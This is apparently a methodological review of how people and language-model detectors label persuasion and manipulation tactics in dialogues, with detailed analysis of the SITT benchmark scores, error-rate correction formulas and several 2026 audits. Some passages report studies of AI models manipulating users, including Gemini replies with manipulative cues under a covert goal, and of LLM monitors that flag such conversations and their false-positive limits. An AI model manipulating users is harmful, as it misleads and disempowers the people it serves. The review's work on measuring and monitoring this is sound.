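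Lay annotators are easier to recruit in large numbers. Iyer, Sycara and Li (2017), in *Detecting type of Persuasion*, had two crowd workers label each argument in their dataset of online debates, court hearings and political speeches. The workers agreed about 65% of the time, and the researchers settled the conflicts by hand. That figure is a raw percentage with no correction for chance, so it can't be compared with an alpha of 0.32.

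Lay people are the better choice when researchers want to know how influence seems to its targets, whose views may differ from the theory. Muir, Dewdney and colleagues (2025), in *Social Influence across conversational contexts*, asked 164 people in the UK about 42 influence techniques. Participants saw persuasive techniques as hidden and manipulative or coercive ones as open, the opposite of what the researchers expected. Individual opinions also varied widely, which is another reason to ask annotators about techniques rather than about manipulation.

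Szczęsny and colleagues combined their annotators' answers by majority vote, counting a technique as present if at least three of the five annotators chose it. In 84 texts no technique had three votes, so a psychologist decided the label. This procedure hides a good deal of disagreement. Annotators saw no influence 474 times, but the final labels treat only 64 texts as free of influence. With five annotators per text, those 64 texts account for at most 320 of the 474. In at least 154 cases, then, an annotator saw no influence in a text that the final labels count as an example of influence.

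The dataset also keeps every individual answer. Researchers can therefore score a detector against the share of annotators who chose each label, which distinguishes a three-to-two vote from a unanimous one. They can also score it separately against the teenagers' or psychologists' answers, but each group's label for a given text is only one person's opinion.

Annotators can choose a label by discussion instead of voting. In the meme study, individual annotators' average kappa with the expert ranged from 0.13 to 0.38 across sessions, while the kappa for their joint answers after discussion ranged from 0.46 to 0.61. The expert met the annotators every week to review their errors, so the annotators may have learned the expert's habits as well as the definitions.

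### When the text does not settle the label

Annotators need a way to record that they can't tell whether a technique is present. Szczęsny and colleagues offered a "hard to assess" option on several questions. When asked whether the target had given in, annotators chose this option 2,032 times, about 45% of their answers. Many of the texts are single utterances with no reply, so it was often the only defensible answer. Among annotators who did give a verdict, kappa was 0.914. Anyone quoting that figure should also report how often annotators chose "hard to assess".

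Annotators chose "hard to assess" only 69 times in 5,100 when judging whether influence was present, even though they disagreed much more on this question. Offering the option is evidently not enough to get annotators to report uncertainty, perhaps because people who fill a gap with a guess don't notice that they are guessing. A test builder could ask annotators to mark the words that settle each label, or to name the missing fact that would. The researchers report no "hard to assess" answers for techniques, so an unsure annotator who left a technique unselected looks the same as one who was certain it was absent.

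The test builder must also decide whether annotators should see more than the model does. Annotators could label each item twice, first with only what the model sees and then with the extra information. Bassi and colleagues used a similar procedure for memes. Their annotators labelled the words of each meme before seeing the picture, then labelled the whole meme. In one anti-vaccine meme, they could identify a "thought-terminating cliché", a phrase that discourages further thought, from the words alone, but they needed the picture to identify a second technique, causal oversimplification.

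For dialogues, annotators could label the transcript first, then label it again after reading the earlier conversation or a note about the speakers' relationship. Changed labels would show where context matters. A model that sees only the transcript will lose points on the second set of labels because it lacks facts the annotators had, while on the first set it can gain points by making the same guess they did. Reporting both scores would show how much each problem affects the results.

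### How disagreement limits a detector's score

Low agreement reduces even an ideal detector's expected score, by an amount that depends on how researchers combine the labels. Suppose that 80% of people would choose a particular label in 20 of 100 dialogues, 40% would choose it in another 20, and nobody would choose it in the other 60. The detector has the exact percentages for each dialogue but can't predict which individuals will do the labelling.

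| Comparison | Calculation | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| One person with another | 2 × 16 / (24 + 24) | 0.67 |
| Detector with one person | 2 × 24 / (40 + 24) | 0.75 |
| Detector with the majority of five people | 2 × 18.8 / (20 + 25.2) | 0.83 |

Each person labels 24 dialogues on average, 16 from the first group of 20 and 8 from the second, and two people have an average of 16 in common. When scored against one person, the detector does best by labelling all 40 dialogues that anyone might choose, which matches 24 of that person's labels on average. When scored against a majority of five annotators, it does best by labelling only the first 20, because at least three of the five will choose a label 94% of the time if 80% of people favour it, but only 32% of the time if 40% do.

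Majority voting raises the limit because it cancels out some of the variation between individuals. It doesn't help when opinion is evenly split, since the majority is then as unpredictable as a single person.

A detector can therefore score higher than the agreement between two people. In Markiewicz and colleagues' training experiment, one model reached a Jaccard similarity of 0.536 with majority labels, well above the 0.359 between pairs of annotators, although the researchers had removed texts without a clear majority. A fairer comparison would score each annotator against the majority of the others, then score the model against the same labels. With five annotators, each majority would come from four votes, so the researchers would need a rule for ties.

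These calculations assume that annotators' errors are independent. If most annotators overlook the same cases, a majority vote will miss them too, and a detector that finds them will be charged with false positives. Suppose a perfect detector finds 100 true cases, but the annotators missed 30 of them. Its recall would still be 1.00, but its precision would appear to be 0.70 and its F1 0.82. A researcher should therefore ask someone to reread a sample of the apparent false positives before counting them as mistakes.

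## Reading a model's scores: the 2025 test on 58 techniques

The low scores for context modification and consistency come from a test of five language models from 2024 and early 2025. Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues ran the test on labelled dialogues they built around the Social Influence Technique Taxonomy (SITT). Far more capable models have come out since, so the scores don't show what current ones can do. They are still worth reading closely because the researchers published enough detail to estimate how many cases the best model found and missed. The same arithmetic applies when someone uses a newer model to count influence tactics.

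### How the test worked

The taxonomy draws mainly on Dariusz Dolinski and Tomasz Grzyb's 2022 review of compliance techniques. Nine expert judges sorted 58 techniques into nine categories: self-image, context modification, biased information, social norms, reciprocity, emotions, liking, authority and consistency.

The researchers took 488 of the 746 dialogues at random from MentalManip, a dataset of manipulative conversations, and 99 from CToMPersu, a dataset of persuasive ones. They generated the other 159 with GPT-4o, about three for each technique. They translated the first two groups into Polish and edited them to make possible instances of influence stand out. Only 43 of the 746 have no technique label, so the collection can't show how common any tactic is in ordinary conversation.

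Eleven annotators with expertise in social influence labelled the dialogues, each specialising in two categories. GPT-4o first predicted which categories a dialogue contained, and the dialogue was assigned to specialists based on that prediction. They marked techniques from their own two categories and noted any other category they saw, so the category labels are more complete than the technique labels. Three experts then checked at least a tenth of each annotator's work. On average, they found 87% of the work they checked consistent with the definitions (range 73% to 100%).

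The five models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and PLLuM, a Polish model that the researchers tested only in Polish. Each model worked in two steps. The first prompt described the nine categories and asked which ones applied to the dialogue. The second listed only the techniques in the categories the model had chosen and asked which were present. A model that missed the consistency category in the first step therefore could not select foot-in-the-door in the second.

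### Scores by category

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest of the models in Polish, with an overall F1 of 0.45 for categories and 0.31 for techniques. In English it also scored highest for techniques (0.29), but Mixtral scored highest for categories (0.40). The table gives Claude's results for each category in Polish. The last two columns are estimates calculated from the published scores.

| Category | Precision | Recall | F1 | Dialogues with the annotators' label | Dialogues Claude flagged | Correct flags |
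|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions | 0.94 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 576 | 288 | 271 |
| Information | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 368 | 285 | 202 |
| Self-image | 0.83 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 312 | 79 | 66 |
| Context modification | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 257 | 72 | 28 |
| Consistency | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 232 | 24 | 18 |
| Liking | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 167 | 167 | 89 |
| Social norms | 0.85 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 153 | 40 | 34 |
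| Authority | 0.71 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 93 | 35 | 25 |
| Reciprocity | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 92 | 44 | 33 |

Multiplying recall by the number of labelled dialogues gives the number of correct flags, and dividing that by precision gives the total number of flags. For the consistency technique, this gives about 19 correct flags out of 25. The published scores are rounded, so the true counts can differ slightly. The only pair of whole numbers that reproduces all three scores is 18 correct flags out of 24.

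Claude's F1 scores for context modification and consistency were similar, but it failed on them in different ways. Claude rarely flagged consistency, but its flags were good evidence of the tactic. Annotators found consistency in 75% of the dialogues it flagged, compared with 31% of all dialogues. For context modification, the figures were 39% and 34%. A difference that small could easily be chance, so Claude's flags for this category were hardly better than picking dialogues at random. The other models did even worse on context modification, and the mean F1 across models was 0.07, the lowest of any category.

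A detector that ignored the text and assigned every category to every dialogue would have an overall F1 of 0.50, higher than any of the five models achieved. As with the invented dialogues, the score is that high only because the labels are common. Annotators gave 2,250 of a possible 6,714 category labels, or about one in three. Claude was still the more useful detector because most of its labels were well above chance.

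The model's published overall precision of 0.65 doesn't match its results for the nine categories, which add up to about 766 correct labels out of 1,035, a precision of 0.74. The overall recall does match. The lower precision implies roughly 150 extra wrong labels, perhaps because the overall score counted replies of "none of the categories" as labels. Anyone comparing a new model with these results should therefore score both models' outputs with the same code, if the original outputs are available.

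In Polish, Claude never correctly identified 11 of the 58 techniques. Eight of the 11 belong to the two weak categories: framing, disrupt-then-reframe, asking well in advance, meeting face to face, that's-not-all, default settings, low ball and "even a penny helps". These results are often based on very few cases. Annotators marked meeting face to face twice and low ball five times. Claude found two of the five cases of foot-in-the-door without a false alarm, for an F1 of 0.57, but finding one more or one fewer would have changed that score a lot.

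### The researchers' explanation

Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues offer their explanation tentatively, writing that the results "may suggest" that these categories require contextual information. They didn't give any model extra context to see whether its scores rose, and the two weak categories differ from the others in ways besides their need for context. They also didn't test their other proposals, which include better reasoning and more data and training.

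The technique scores allow a rough check of whether missing context was the main problem. If it was, Claude should have done better on techniques whose deciding fact is usually in the sentence itself. It found 4 of 88 such cases, compared with 8 of 50 that depend on an earlier turn and 2 of 21 that depend on something outside the text. The first figure is low mainly because Claude missed all 49 cases of that's-not-all, but even without those it found only 4 of 39. The counts are small and the technique labels are incomplete, but there is no sign that the techniques needing the least context were the easiest.

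The researchers also describe the models as cautious: they flagged little, but their flags were highly accurate. This description fits Claude on emotions, where 94% of its flags were correct, but it doesn't fit the results for context modification or liking, or those for GPT-4o, whose category labels in Polish were correct only about half the time.

They see this caution as an advantage, since a monitor that rarely raises false alarms is less likely to interfere with free speech. That is reasonable if the monitor's job is to issue warnings or accusations. But for someone who wants to know how common a tactic is, missed cases are as damaging as false alarms.

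### From scores to rates

An auditor who relied on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's labels would report consistency tactics in 3% of these dialogues, while the annotators found them in 31%. The auditor would also rank consistency last among the categories instead of fifth. Liking would appear seven times as common as consistency, although the annotators found liking less often than consistency.

The count for liking would be exactly right, at 167, even though nearly half of the flagged dialogues would be wrong. Precision and recall were equal, so there would be as many false positives as missed cases. An accurate total therefore doesn't prove that the individual labels are accurate.

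If the auditor knows how often the detector makes each kind of error, a standard formula can correct the measured rate. Let r be the detector's recall, and let f be its false-positive rate, meaning the share of dialogues without the tactic that it flags anyway. If the tactic is present in a share t of the dialogues, the detector will flag a share m:

m = r × t + f × (1 − t)

Solving for t gives:

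t = (m − f) / (r − f)

For consistency, r is 18 / 232, or 0.078. Claude wrongly flagged 6 of the 514 dialogues without the label, so f is 0.012. It flagged 24 of 746 dialogues in all, so m is 0.032. With unrounded figures, the formula gives:

t = 0.0205 / 0.0659 = 0.31

The answer is correct because the error rates come from the same dialogues, so it shows only that the algebra is right. The formula becomes useful when the auditor applies it to new conversations.

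Multiplying the number of flags by precision and dividing by recall, as in the ten invented dialogues, gives the same answer here but can be far off for other data, because precision depends on how common the tactic is. Suppose that only 5% of 10,000 new conversations contain a consistency tactic and that r and f stay the same. The detector would flag about 39 of the 500 true cases and 111 of the other 9,500, so its precision would fall from 0.75 to 0.26. An auditor who still assumed 0.75 would estimate that 14% of the conversations contained the tactic, whereas the formula with r and f would give the correct 5%.

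Even the better formula is unstable when recall is very low, because it divides by the difference between r and f. If that difference is small, any error in the measured rate becomes much larger in the corrected one.

| Category | r | f | r − f | Change in the corrected rate for each point of change in the measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions | 0.47 | 0.10 | 0.37 | about 3 points |
| Consistency | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.07 | about 15 points |
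| Context modification | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.02 | about 50 points |

If the detector flagged consistency in 2% of a new set of conversations, the corrected rate would be 13%. At 4% flagged, it would be 43%, and at 1%, it would be slightly below zero, which is impossible. The correction is useless in practice for context modification because Claude flagged dialogues with and without the tactic at nearly the same rate.

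The error rates are uncertain because they rest on only 18 correct flags and 6 false ones. The 95% confidence intervals run from about 5% to 12% for the recall for consistency, and from about 0.5% to 2.5% for the false-positive rate. If the model again flags 3.2% of an auditor's new conversations, the true rate could be anywhere from 8% to 60%, depending on the error rates within those intervals. Combining the extremes like this overstates the uncertainty somewhat, but more machine labels would not reduce it, because the error rates would still come from the same few cases.

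Having people label a random sample would be better. If 31% of conversations contain the tactic, 200 labelled conversations give an estimate with a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. But this doesn't work for rare tactics. If one conversation in a thousand contains the tactic, a sample of 200 will probably contain none.

Comparisons between groups are safer than absolute rates, but only if the detector makes the same errors in each group. On the same SITT dialogues, Claude gave about 12% fewer category labels in English than in Polish, while Mixtral gave about 23% more. An auditor who used either model to compare Polish and English speakers might report a cultural difference that came entirely from the model.

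A similar question applies to *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026), which used GPT-4o to code persuasion tactics in 214,646 fact-checked claims. It reports appeals to commitment and consistency in 32% of the English claims and 14% of the Arabic ones. That gap could be partly real and partly due to differences in how well GPT-4o recognises such appeals in the two languages.

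### Audits that count tactics with a model

Consistency tactics can be common in persuasive text by language models when people do the counting. In *Mind What You Ask For* (Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2025), four researchers read 517 responses from models instructed to persuade. They found commitment and consistency in 41.8% of the responses, counting a response only when at least three of the four agreed. A detector with the error rates that Claude showed on SITT would have flagged about 4%. The two projects define consistency somewhat differently, so the comparison only illustrates how much a count can depend on who or what does the coding.

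Several studies from 2026 use newer models to label far more text than people could read. Their results depend on how well the models label that text, and each research team checked this differently.

#### Spontaneous persuasion

In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) simulated 6,000 conversations between a user and one of five models, using questions from Reddit about mental health, marketing, politics and general knowledge. Gemini 2.5 Flash then labelled each reply with up to three techniques from a list of 40. It found at least one technique in all but three of the 7,657 replies. The most common was logical appeal, at 68.9%, followed by framing, at 34.3%.

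To check the classifier, Gemini, two experts labelled 53 of the models' replies. The researchers counted a technique as present if either expert had chosen it. Gemini scored 98.1% on "accuracy@3", which seems to mean that at least one of its labels was right for 52 of the 53 replies. Its "precision@3" was 58.3%, so about four in ten of its labels were wrong even by this generous standard.

These figures support the claim that almost every reply contains some technique, but because the list includes logical appeal, this mostly means that models give reasons for what they say. The figures offer much less support for the rates of individual techniques. Poungpeth and colleagues report no recall and no scores for each technique, so nobody can correct framing's 34.3% rate. The classifier could also assign at most three labels per reply, so it had to leave out some techniques whenever a reply used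 more than three.

Gemini found a technique in 63.4% of 372 human comments on the same Reddit posts, a much lower share than in the models' replies. But it was also less accurate on human comments, with an accuracy@3 of 73.3% in a separate check of 65 of them. Some of the difference between people and models may therefore come from the difference in Gemini's accuracy.

#### Harmful manipulation

Akbulut and colleagues used a language model as a judge to look for eight manipulative cues in Gemini's replies, and tested it against human labels on two sets of examples. The first set contained clear examples, each labelled by two to five outside experts, and the judge's accuracy was 0.948. The second set contained up to 100 replies per cue that an earlier version of the judge had flagged. Two people labelled each reply, and the judge's accuracy was 0.573.

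The earlier judge chose every reply in the second set, so that set can't show which manipulative replies it missed. The judge's high recall comes only from the clear examples. On a small sample of the difficult replies, outside experts agreed slightly more with the judge (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.15) than with lay annotators (−0.046). Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the judge has captured a more stable idea of the cues than lay people have, but an alpha of 0.15 is only a little better than chance.

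False positives matter more with eight cues than with one, because the judge has eight chances to flag each reply. If the published accuracy, precision and recall pool all the cues, they imply that the judge wrongly flagged about 4.6% of the clear negative examples. With that error rate on each of eight independent cues, it would flag about 31% of replies that contained no manipulation. But it flagged only 8.8% of replies when Gemini had a covert goal but no instruction to manipulate. The judge must therefore have made fewer such errors in the real conversations than on the validation set, so its validation figures can't be used directly in the correction formula.

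A much lower error rate could still noticeably affect the 8.8%. If the judge wrongly found each cue in one in 200 replies, it would flag about 4% of replies that contain none of the cues. The difference between the 8.8% and the 30.3% for explicit instructions is more reliable. If r and f are the same under both sets of instructions, the false positives cancel out, and the true difference is at least as large as the measured 21.5 percentage points.

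#### Disempowerment in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week of December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, a broader subject than influence tactics. Judging distortion also requires personal context, because whether a message reflects someone's values depends on what those values are. Transcripts rarely show this, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for distortion, on a four-level scale from none to severe.

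A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations that seemed irrelevant, leaving 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated those on three kinds of potential distortion and four risk factors, such as the user's vulnerability. The most common severe form was reality distortion, in 0.076% of all the conversations.

To validate Opus's ratings, one person rated 50 English conversations on all seven scales. Opus matched 74.29% of these 350 ratings exactly and came within one level on 96.29%. The researchers chose the conversations from ones that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, and deliberately included many that an earlier classifier had rated severe. This sample is suitable for testing whether the model can grade severity, but it gives little evidence about false positives in ordinary conversations.

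The 0.076% figure amounts to about 1,140 conversations, or 1% of the 110,233 that Opus rated. If Opus wrongly rated 1% of them as severe, false positives alone could account for nearly the whole result. Fifty conversations are too few to rule this out, because even if Opus had made no such error in any of them, the true error rate could still be as high as 6%. Checking about 300 randomly chosen conversations from the 110,233 and finding no false positives would lower that limit to 1%.

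Sharma and colleagues also tested the first filter on 5,000 conversations. The filter removed 12.07% of those that Opus rated moderate or severe on at least one scale. This test compares one model with another, so it would not reveal conversations that both models misclassified.

The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user regretting a message that Claude had written and they had sent. They found actual distortion of users' actions in 0.018% of conversations, which they think is probably a lower bound because people who regret following advice may never return to the chat to say so. They had only a handful of positive examples for testing this classifier. They argue that false positives must be rare, because otherwise they would have found many while searching for those examples. This is a good reason to rule out a high error rate, but 0.018% is only about 270 conversations,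 and wrongly flagging one conversation in 10,000 would produce 150 of them.

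## Finding the cause of a low score

Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues gave the annotators and the models the same Polish dialogues, so if the dialogues left out facts that a reader needs, both lacked them. Missing facts can make the labels unreliable, but they can't by themselves explain why the models and the annotators disagreed.

The low score must therefore have another cause. People may know something the model doesn't, such as that insurers often renew policies automatically, or they may draw an inference that it misses. The labels may be so unclear that careful readers would often disagree with them. Or the researchers may have given the annotators better instructions than they gave the model. Missing knowledge and missed inferences are faults in the model, but unclear labels and worse instructions would lower even an excellent reader's score.

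This argument depends on annotators and models having seen the same text, which may not be true of the 159 dialogues that GPT-4o wrote. The researchers asked it to put a line headed "Context:" before each example and, where possible, to give the manipulator's aim under the heading "Motive:". They don't report whether they kept these lines or who saw them. If only the annotators saw them, missing information could explain part of the gap. The argument is also weaker for the English scores, because GPT-4o produced the English versions from the Polish ones and the annotators never labelled them.

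### What the researchers told the models

The first prompt gave an example for every one of the nine categories except consistency. The English description of consistency was one sentence about people's need to keep their beliefs, declarations and actions in line. The Polish prompt, which produced the Claude scores discussed here, described consistency in three sentences but also gave no example.

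| Category | Examples in the Polish prompt | Claude's recall | Category labels | Technique labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 4 | 0.55 | 368 | 414 |
| Liking | 3 | 0.53 | 167 | 66 |
| Emotions | 1 | 0.47 | 576 | 1,255 |
| Reciprocity | 3 | 0.36 | 92 | 42 |
| Authority | 1 | 0.27 | 93 | 19 |
| Social norms | 3 | 0.22 | 153 | 116 |
| Self-image | 3 | 0.21 | 312 | 106 |
| Context modification | 3 | 0.11 | 257 | 45 |
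| Consistency | 0 | 0.08 | 232 | 114 |

(The last column adds up the counts for each category's techniques, so a dialogue with two techniques from one category counts twice.)

Claude's recall was lowest for the category with no example, but the number of examples doesn't predict recall for the other categories. Claude found a much larger share of the emotional cases, which had one example, than of the self-image cases, which had three.

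Context modification had three examples, but only one illustrates a technique that the taxonomy places under context modification. In the first example, a salesperson asks a customer easy questions, such as whether their family's health matters to them. After several yeses, the customer finds it harder to refuse health insurance. This is almost the same as the four walls technique, which the taxonomy places under consistency. A model that followed the example would label such a dialogue as context modification, and the scoring would count both a false positive for context modification and a missed case of consistency.

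The second example describes a shop that puts expensive products at eye level and cheaper ones on lower shelves. This fits the category's definition, but it isn't one of the seven techniques and would rarely occur in a conversation. Only the third example, a half-price concert ticket available just for today, clearly uses a listed technique, unavailability. Claude found all three dialogues that annotators had marked with unavailability, but it also gave the label to about 12 others.

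Anyone with Claude's original answers could test whether the first example misled it. Annotators labelled 31% of the dialogues in the whole collection as consistency. If the example misled Claude, that share should be much higher among the roughly 44 dialogues where Claude wrongly flagged context modification.

The prompt also discouraged positive answers with the instruction "Don't try to force it" and a reminder that the text might contain no influence, although 703 of the 746 dialogues had at least one technique label. When a model's reply was hard to interpret, the researchers counted it as finding nothing, which could lower recall further. The prompt's wording and this rule applied to every category, so they may help explain why the models missed so much overall, but not why they did worst on these two categories.

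The annotators' guidelines contained no such warning. Annotators were asked to examine each sentence separately for techniques and were given a definition and an example of each technique. Someone looking for consistency could therefore compare a dialogue with eight specific patterns. The model received those patterns only after it had chosen the category, so it could not use them to make that choice.

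A different prompt can produce the opposite error. In *Multilabel Classification of Persuasion Techniques with self-improving LLM agent*, Sawiński, Węcel and Księżniak (2025) asked models a separate yes-or-no question about each of 25 persuasion techniques, with a definition and an example. The texts were parliamentary debates and social media posts in five Slavic languages, including Polish. GPT-4.1-mini had a recall of 0.78 but a precision of only 0.15, and the two other models also gave far too many positive answers. The techniques and texts differ from those in SITT, so these figures don't predict how Claude would have done with such questions. But they suggest that the SITT models' caution may have depended a lot on how the researchers asked.

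Sawiński and colleagues then showed GPT-4.1-mini the examples it had got wrong and had it suggest better definitions. The average definition grew from 564 to 1,733 characters, and F1 rose for every model except Llama. A one-sentence definition may have been too short for a category as varied as consistency.

Better prompts don't always improve a model's output enough. In *Using LLMs for Pre-Annotation of Emotional Manipulation Techniques in a Low-Resource Language*, Butkienė, Šukys and colleagues (2026) used language models to look for 14 manipulation techniques in 1,000 Lithuanian online comments. Refining the prompts step by step made the output more stable, but they still judged its quality too low for pre-annotation, in which a model proposes labels before people do their own labeling.

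### How the researchers produced the labels

GPT-4o's predictions decided which specialists read each dialogue, so a wrong prediction could leave a technique unlabelled. The annotators who specialised in consistency also covered social norms. If GPT-4o predicted neither category, none of them would read the dialogue, and nobody would mark a consistency technique in it.

GPT-4o's instructions for these predictions made the confusion between consistency and context modification worse, because their only example of context modification was the four walls technique, a chain of easy "yes" questions. GPT-4o may therefore have sent dialogues with this technique to the context specialists, which could select consistency as a category but could not name the technique.

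Both categories are missing many technique labels. Annotators marked context modification in 257 dialogues but named its techniques only 45 times, so at least 212 of those dialogues have no technique label. For the consistency category, at least 118 of 232 dialogues have none. The category labels may still be right, but a researcher can't tell what the annotators had in mind.

The Authority category shows how much of this gap the procedure alone can produce. It contains only one technique, so every dialogue with the category label should also have the technique label, but 93 dialogues have the category label and only 19 have the technique label. The researchers had planned for specialists to label the remaining techniques in another round, but they published the results before that round took place.

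Specialist confirmation also seems to matter for the authority labels. Claude flagged authority in 9 of the 19 dialogues (47%) that a specialist had marked, but in at most 16 of the other 74 dialogues (22%) with the category label. The unconfirmed labels may be less reliable, or they may mark weaker cases.

In a similar comparison, the two weak categories show no such difference. Claude found about 11% of the context modification cases and about 8% of the consistency cases, whether or not annotators had named a technique. These figures are rough, and they understate how often Claude recognised the confirmed cases, because it had to choose both the right category and the right technique. Even so, they give little reason to think that removing the unconfirmed labels would raise its scores much.

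The researchers also pooled the labels from everyone who read a dialogue, which was 3.3 people on average. One person's opinion was therefore enough. Suppose that three annotators each see consistency in 12% of dialogues, and that they agree no more often than chance. The share of dialogues with at least one such label would be:

1 − (1 − 0.12)³ = 0.32

That is close to the actual share of 31%. A fourth reader as good as the other three would also label 12% of the dialogues but would match only 12% of the pooled labels, a recall of 0.12, which is not far above Claude's 0.08. Real annotators presumably agree more often than this, so the true effect is smaller, but pooling always makes it harder for one reader to find every label.

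In their experiment on annotator training, Markiewicz and colleagues tried two rules for combining five people's answers. Models scored much worse when a label needed two votes than when it needed three. Some of that drop may have come from the training examples, since the looser rule applied to them too. Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues required only one vote.

Pooling could hurt these two categories more than others if annotators agreed less about them. The researchers don't report agreement by category, so we can't tell whether they did. They acknowledge that they held no calibration session, which would have let annotators settle questions such as which category a chain of "yes" questions belongs to.

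Finally, the dialogues had changed a good deal before anyone labelled them. The translation prompt for the 587 dialogues from existing datasets contained instructions to make the manipulation "much more prominent" and to work out where it was and how to amplify it. A second prompt was meant to make the wording more natural and allowed major changes as long as the manipulation remained. Neither prompt required the model to preserve the setting, the order of events or earlier promises.

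A rewrite could therefore strengthen a threat while cutting the earlier agreement that made it a consistency tactic. Such rewrites may be one reason annotators found emotional appeals in 77% of the dialogues. This wouldn't make their labels wrong, since they read the rewritten versions. But the rewritten dialogues could contain obvious emotional pressure and weaker evidence of consistency, and a model that reported only the most obvious tactic would miss the others.

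### Evidence from individual techniques

Within the two weak categories, Claude did no better on the techniques that need the least context. Techniques from other categories provide another way to check whether missing context was the main problem.

| Technique | Category | What the label depends on | Cases | Found by Claude | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birthday effect | Reciprocity | Other people have been kind to the listener that day | 2 | 2 | 0.80 |
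| We've already given | Reciprocity | The speaker has helped someone who matters to the listener | 5 | 4 | 0.73 |
| Foot-in-the-door | Consistency | The listener has already granted a smaller request | 5 | 2 | 0.57 |
| Door-in-the-face | Reciprocity | The listener has just refused a larger request | 7 | 1 | 0.22 |
| Low ball | Consistency | The listener accepted better terms | 5 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Script of mindless action | Information | The speaker gives a reason, however trivial, for a request | 77 | 1 | 0.03 |
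| That's-not-all | Consistency | The speaker reveals the benefits of an offer bit by bit | 49 | 0 | 0.00 |

Two cases of the birthday effect and five of foot-in-the-door are too few to prove much. The reciprocity category is better evidence. All six of its techniques depend on something that happened earlier, such as a favour, a gift or a refusal. Claude found 23 of the 42 reciprocity cases, compared with 9 of 114 in the consistency category.

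A model can detect a technique that depends on the past. Speakers who want a favour returned have a reason to mention the original one, so the reciprocity dialogues may contain more of the facts needed to detect the technique. The prompt may also have helped. Each of its three reciprocity examples came with a note on why the listener would feel obliged, but the model had to infer what a consistency tactic looks like.

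That's-not-all seems to be the clearest evidence against missing context as the cause of a low score, because its cue is usually in the dialogue itself. For example, a seller names a price, then adds free shipping and a gadget. Claude missed all 49 cases, but it could name the technique only in the 24 dialogues it had flagged for consistency. We would expect fewer than two cases in 24 dialogues chosen at random. The result therefore shows that Claude didn't connect these dialogues with consistency, but it doesn't show that Claude can't recognise the technique.

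Claude may have been following the prompt correctly. The category description refers to people's earlier declarations and actions, but the definition of that's-not-all mentions neither. A reader could just as reasonably treat the free gadget as a gift and choose reciprocity. If the researchers had asked about the technique directly, the result might have been very different.

The 49 labels are also worth checking. GPT-4o wrote only about three dialogues for each technique, so annotators must have found that's-not-all in at least 46 dialogues that nobody had written to illustrate it. Some of these may contain a sales pitch, but others may show a person who keeps adding arguments. The dataset is public, so a researcher could read all 49 dialogues in an afternoon.

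Script of mindless action is a fairer test of whether Claude can recognise a cue in the text, because a reader needs no hidden fact to see that a speaker gave a reason for a request. Claude identified the technique's category, biased information, in more than half of the labelled dialogues, and the category prompt included an example of the technique. Claude still found only 1 of 77 cases, so adding an example to the prompt doesn't guarantee success. People give reasons for most requests, so Claude may have seen ordinary conversation where the annotators saw a technique.

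*From Detection to Explanation* (Markiewicz, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, corrected some of these faults. The researchers selected 238 SITT dialogues with 11 emotional techniques, and three psychologists checked the labels, each taking a share of the dialogues. The researchers gave the models the list of techniques without describing any earlier category step. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an F1 of 0.38, GPT-4o had 0.22, and OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason before answering, had 0.51.

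The researchers gave all the models the same texts and prompt, and scored their answers against the same labels. The large gap between o3 and GPT-4o must therefore come from the models. The scores are probably higher than they would be on dialogues in general, because the researchers kept only those in which at least one model had correctly identified a technique. The study also left out context modification and consistency, so it can't show how much it would help to use better labels and a direct question for those two.

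The techniques provide little evidence that missing facts were the main cause. The mismatch between categories and techniques best explains the low score for the that's-not-all technique, and poor examples probably made both categories harder to recognise. The results for o3 suggest that weak models also contributed. It is unclear how much each cause contributed, because Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues didn't vary them separately.

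### A test with matched dialogues

A new test could separate the causes by changing one fact at a time. Researchers would write several versions of the same scene, with the deciding fact stated, implied or withheld. Each version would need a matching innocent scene, where the correct answer is "no", because otherwise a model could get a perfect score by always answering "yes".

For limited choice, the scene could be a salesperson asking, "Would Tuesday or Thursday suit you?"

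| Version | Limited choice | Ordinary question |
|---|---|---|
| Stated | A note lists the salesperson as free all week | A note lists the salesperson as free only on Tuesday and Thursday |
| Implied | The customer asks about Friday, and the salesperson agrees at once | The customer asks about Friday, and the salesperson apologises and suggests the following week |
| Withheld | The question alone | The same question alone |

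This design suits the nine context modification and consistency techniques where the deciding fact is earlier in the dialogue or outside it. The six that depend on the sentence itself could serve as a comparison, since a model that scored just as low on them would have some problem besides context.

Szczęsny and colleagues came close to such a design when they generated their dialogues about teenagers, asking for some techniques to be "subtle and discreet" and others "obvious and explicit". But the subtle and obvious dialogues also differed in topic and setting, which could affect how hard they were to label. In a matched set, the two versions would differ only in the deciding fact.

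People and models should receive the same instructions, with the same definitions, equally good examples for every category and a "can't tell" option. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) had people and models rate sentences on a ten-point scale, and in its first experiment the models' prompt was identical to the participants' instructions. In an influence test, no person should read two versions of the same scene, and the model should start a new conversation for each version.

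The researcher could also test the instructions. *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (2023) gave people and models the same instructions, some of them deliberately misleading. It used examples that were as easy and unambiguous as possible, to measure the effect of the instructions and not the difficulty of the task. Similarly, the researcher could give half of the people and half of the model runs the original SITT category prompt, and give the rest a version with balanced examples. If people also missed consistency tactics under the original prompt, the prompt would be the cause.

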